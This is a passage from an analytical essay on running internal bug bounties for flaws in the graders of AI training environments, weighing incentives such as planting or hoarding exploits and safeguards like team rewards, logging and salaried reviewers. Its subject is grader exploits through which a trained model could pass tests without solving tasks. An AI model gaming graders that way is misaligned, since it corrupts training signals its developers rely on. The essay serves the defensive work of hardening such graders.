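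Checking the reports took a lot of time. Dynatrace also mentions a fairness problem, because employees with a security background could argue more convincingly for a flaw's worst possible consequences. This should matter less for flaws in graders, because the company can count the affected tasks itself.

The other account comes from Intigriti, which sells bounty services. In Hammond's *Here's how running an internal bug bounty program can boost your company's security posture* (2022), Pascal Schulz of Intigriti recalls running an internal program for a former employer. It took three months of his work plus time from colleagues. Most of that time went into screening reports, since two people evaluated every finding for the sake of fairness. He warns in a later post, Hammond's *Considerations for running an internal bug bounty program* (2022), that employees lose interest when replies and payments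 are slow.

Neither account is strong evidence. Dynatrace doesn't say how many flaws there were or compare them with what its engineers would have found anyway, and Intigriti profits when companies run bounties. Schulz doesn't name his former employer, so the two accounts could describe the same program. Both also report successes, and a company that caught its staff planting flaws would have little reason to blog about it.

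The evidence on whether rewards work on salaried staff is much better, though it concerns ideas for improvements rather than reports of flaws. *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, 2017) studied 19 teams with more than 11,000 employees at HCL Technologies, an outsourcing company based in India. All the employees could already suggest improvements through an internal website. For 13 months, HCL rewarded members of randomly chosen teams when a client approved an idea.

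The reward substantially improved the quality of ideas, measured by the shares of ideas that HCL implemented or passed on to clients. More employees took part, but each submitted fewer ideas, so the total didn't change. Gibbs and colleagues found no evidence that money displaced people's existing motivation, and participation remained broader after the reward ended.

This gives some support to the second premise, that pay draws skilled effort to the exploits that matter. HCL paid only for approved ideas, much as a bounty program pays only for accepted reports, and its employees seem to have concentrated on their better ideas. But the experiment doesn't test the fourth premise, because employees don't normally cause a problem so that they can suggest a solution.

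HCL's rewards were also smaller than the company's largest ones. An approved idea earned a junior employee about 2.2% of a month's after-tax pay, and the highest client rating added about 40%. For an engineer on $200,000 a year, the High payout is 15% of a month's salary and the Critical payout is 150%. The experiment provides little evidence about prizes of that size.

### Paying people to build and to break

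Prime Intellect pays bounties for building environments. Algora's *Bounties*, a page on a site that hosts bounties for code, lists, for example, $800 for turning SWE-bench Verified into an environment and $1,200 for a harder one based on a research paper. Prime Intellect expects contributors to understand their code and answer questions about anything odd in it, and doesn't accept AI authorship as an excuse. Its rules for builders don't offer a payout for breaking an environment later.

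If the company paid the same people to build environments and to find flaws in them, a flawed environment could earn its builder more than a sound one. A builder who leaves in a High-tier flaw and splits the bounty with a friend would get $800 for the environment plus $1,250 from the bounty, while one who spends an extra day on the tests would get only the $800.

Honest builders have a weaker form of the same incentive. The company pays them when it accepts the environment, so the quickest way to earn the next $800 is to write tests just good enough to pass review. The company then pays twice, once for the weak tests and again when a colleague reports what they missed.

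Separating the two groups completely, though, would waste what builders know about where graders tend to fail. Dynatrace's employees reportedly learned to read source code from a different perspective by attacking it. Builders who attack other people's tasks might similarly learn to write better tests. A reasonable compromise is to let builders attack only types of tasks they don't write, and to hold back part of the building fee until the environment has survived a search for exploits.

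### How well the safeguards work

Of the five main safeguards the company could use, only team rewards and paid search hours reduce all four harms to some degree. Barring authors, keeping logs and charging the supplier each leave at least one harm unchanged or make it worse.

| Safeguard | Planting | Hoarding | Tipping off | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barring authors from their own graders | Requires an accomplice | Authors may stay silent | More tempting | Little effect |
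| Logs of authorship and access | Shows suspicious pairs | Shows delays if someone ran the exploit | Shows who saw it first | No effect |
| Team rewards | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Harmless within a team | Less pressure to search |
| Paid search hours with a small bonus | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Protects the other hours |
| Charging repairs to the supplier | Can cost more than it earns | Gives authors a reason to hide flaws | Authors may pay for silence | Encourages careful tests |

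The obvious rule is to bar people from collecting bounties on bugs in their own code. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022) proposed this rule for in-house bounties but noted that people would get around it by selling easy bugs in their code to colleagues. The rule still helps, because an accomplice takes half the money and could later reveal the scheme.

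But the rule excludes the people with the best information, the authors themselves. The main economic argument for a bounty is that a contractor who remembers rushing some tests knows where to look. Paying authors for each flaw they report in their own work would recreate the Siemens problem. Instead, the company could give every author a few paid hours to revise their tasks before training starts, whether or not they find anything. Authors would then have time to fix rushed tests and would gain nothing by planting flaws.

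Logging takes little extra work, since version control already records who wrote each line. The company would also need to record who opened bounty reports or the attacker's results. HackerOne planned to improve its logging after its own incident, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*.

The company shouldn't treat a suspicious pattern in those logs as proof. Suppose one person has six accepted reports, four of them in tasks by a contractor who wrote 2% of all tasks. If exploits were spread evenly across tasks, the chance of at least four would be about 1 in 430,000. If that contractor's tests are weak enough that their tasks contain 20% of all exploits, the chance is about 1 in 60. A finder who notices that a colleague's tests are weak will sensibly keep returning to them, so the pattern justifies a conversation and a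 closer look at the tests.

Team rewards reduce what each person can earn, which weakens every temptation but also the incentive to search. If ten people share the $2,500 payout, a four-hour search with a one-in-five chance of success earns the searcher an average of $50. The company could instead reward a team when independent searchers find few exploits in its graders. Planting an exploit would then hurt the planter's own team. The company would have to exclude voluntary reports from that count, or colleagues would press each other not to file them.

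Charging the supplier makes planting defects unprofitable if the charge is large enough. If the company holds back $200 per affected task and a planted defect affects 20 tasks, the supplier loses $4,000 to gain a $2,500 payout. The charge also gives honest suppliers a strong reason to conceal mistakes or dispute reports. Another commenter on the same blog, who said he had once run something similar at work, advised using an in-house scheme to reward people and never to punish them. The company can charge vendors that sell it whole sets of tasks but not individual contractors, and waive the charge when the vendor reports the flaw first.

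Paying for search hours does best against the four harms together. Suppose the company pays 20 volunteers $100 an hour for four hours each, plus a $500 bonus for each High exploit. If they find four, which is the usual rate, the hours cost $8,000 and the bonuses $2,000, so each exploit costs $2,500, the same as the ordinary payout. A planter now has $500 to split instead of $2,500, contractors get paid even when they find nothing, and the fixed number of hours limits how much other work can suffer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports such a limit, because an employer that can't measure and reward some tasks can instead restrict how people spend their time.

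The drawback of guaranteed pay is that the company also pays for unpromising searches, which people would avoid under a pure bounty. Some people will volunteer expecting to do little work, and the company has to drop those whose records show that they barely tried.

### The case for salaried reviewers

If fixed hours and small bonuses work better than large payouts, the company might do even better by dropping the bounty and hiring people to attack graders full time. Reviewers who build nothing can't plant flaws in their own work, and on a fixed salary they gain nothing by holding back an exploit or passing it to a friend. Their job also includes repairing graders, attacking the repairs and confirming that correct solutions still pass, so they have no reason to neglect these tasks.

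Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze job design, and find that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another. This supports taking the search for exploits away from the engineers who maintain the graders. Taken strictly, the model also implies strong rewards for the searchers, because their finds are easy to count. But a good search also includes recording which graders withstood attack and repairing the ones that failed. A count of exploits leaves out that work, so a salary is still easier to defend.

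A reviewer is not clearly more expensive than a bounty, either. If the bounty brings in 280 reports and 70 High exploits, it costs $196,000, or $2,800 per exploit including checks. One reviewer at $100 an hour costs $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year. If the reviewer spent half of those hours on four-hour searches, each with a one-in-five chance of success, they would find about 50 exploits and have 1,000 hours left for repairs. The odds would fall for both the reviewer and bounty hunters as the easy exploits ran out. Individual employees can be very productive at this work, like the Google researcher who found 263 Chrome bugs.

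Large payouts could also make reviewers harder to recruit. In Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*, the security specialist Katie Moussouris argues that companies offering huge bounties will eventually price themselves out of hiring top talent. She says she warned Apple of this when it began offering a million dollars. If a company pays an internal bounty of $25,000 for one exploit in a shared grader, its best reviewer has a reason to ask for a transfer to a job eligible for payouts.

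For the five shared graders, reviewers seem better than a bounty. A small team can learn all five thoroughly, while the engineers who know them best wrote them and would have to be barred from the bounty. The $25,000 payout also creates the largest temptation in the scheme. The company would do better to spend that money on a reviewer.

The argument is weaker for the 1,000 separate tasks. A reviewer can't know which of 100 contractors ran out of time, or which rule of thumb in a specialist field a test gets wrong. Reviewers could ask the contractors, but people are reluctant to criticize a colleague's work without a reward. In the security data, new searchers also seem to find bugs that existing ones miss.

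A small reward for telling reviewers where to look would be enough to get contractors to report suspected weaknesses. A contractor would name the task and describe the weakness, a reviewer would try to build the exploit, and the contractor would get perhaps $100 if the exploit worked. Contractors would no longer need to spend unpaid hours on a proof. With a $100 reward, a contractor who earns $50,000 a year from the company and has to split the reward with a friend would gain from planting a flaw only if the chance of getting caught were below about 0.1%.
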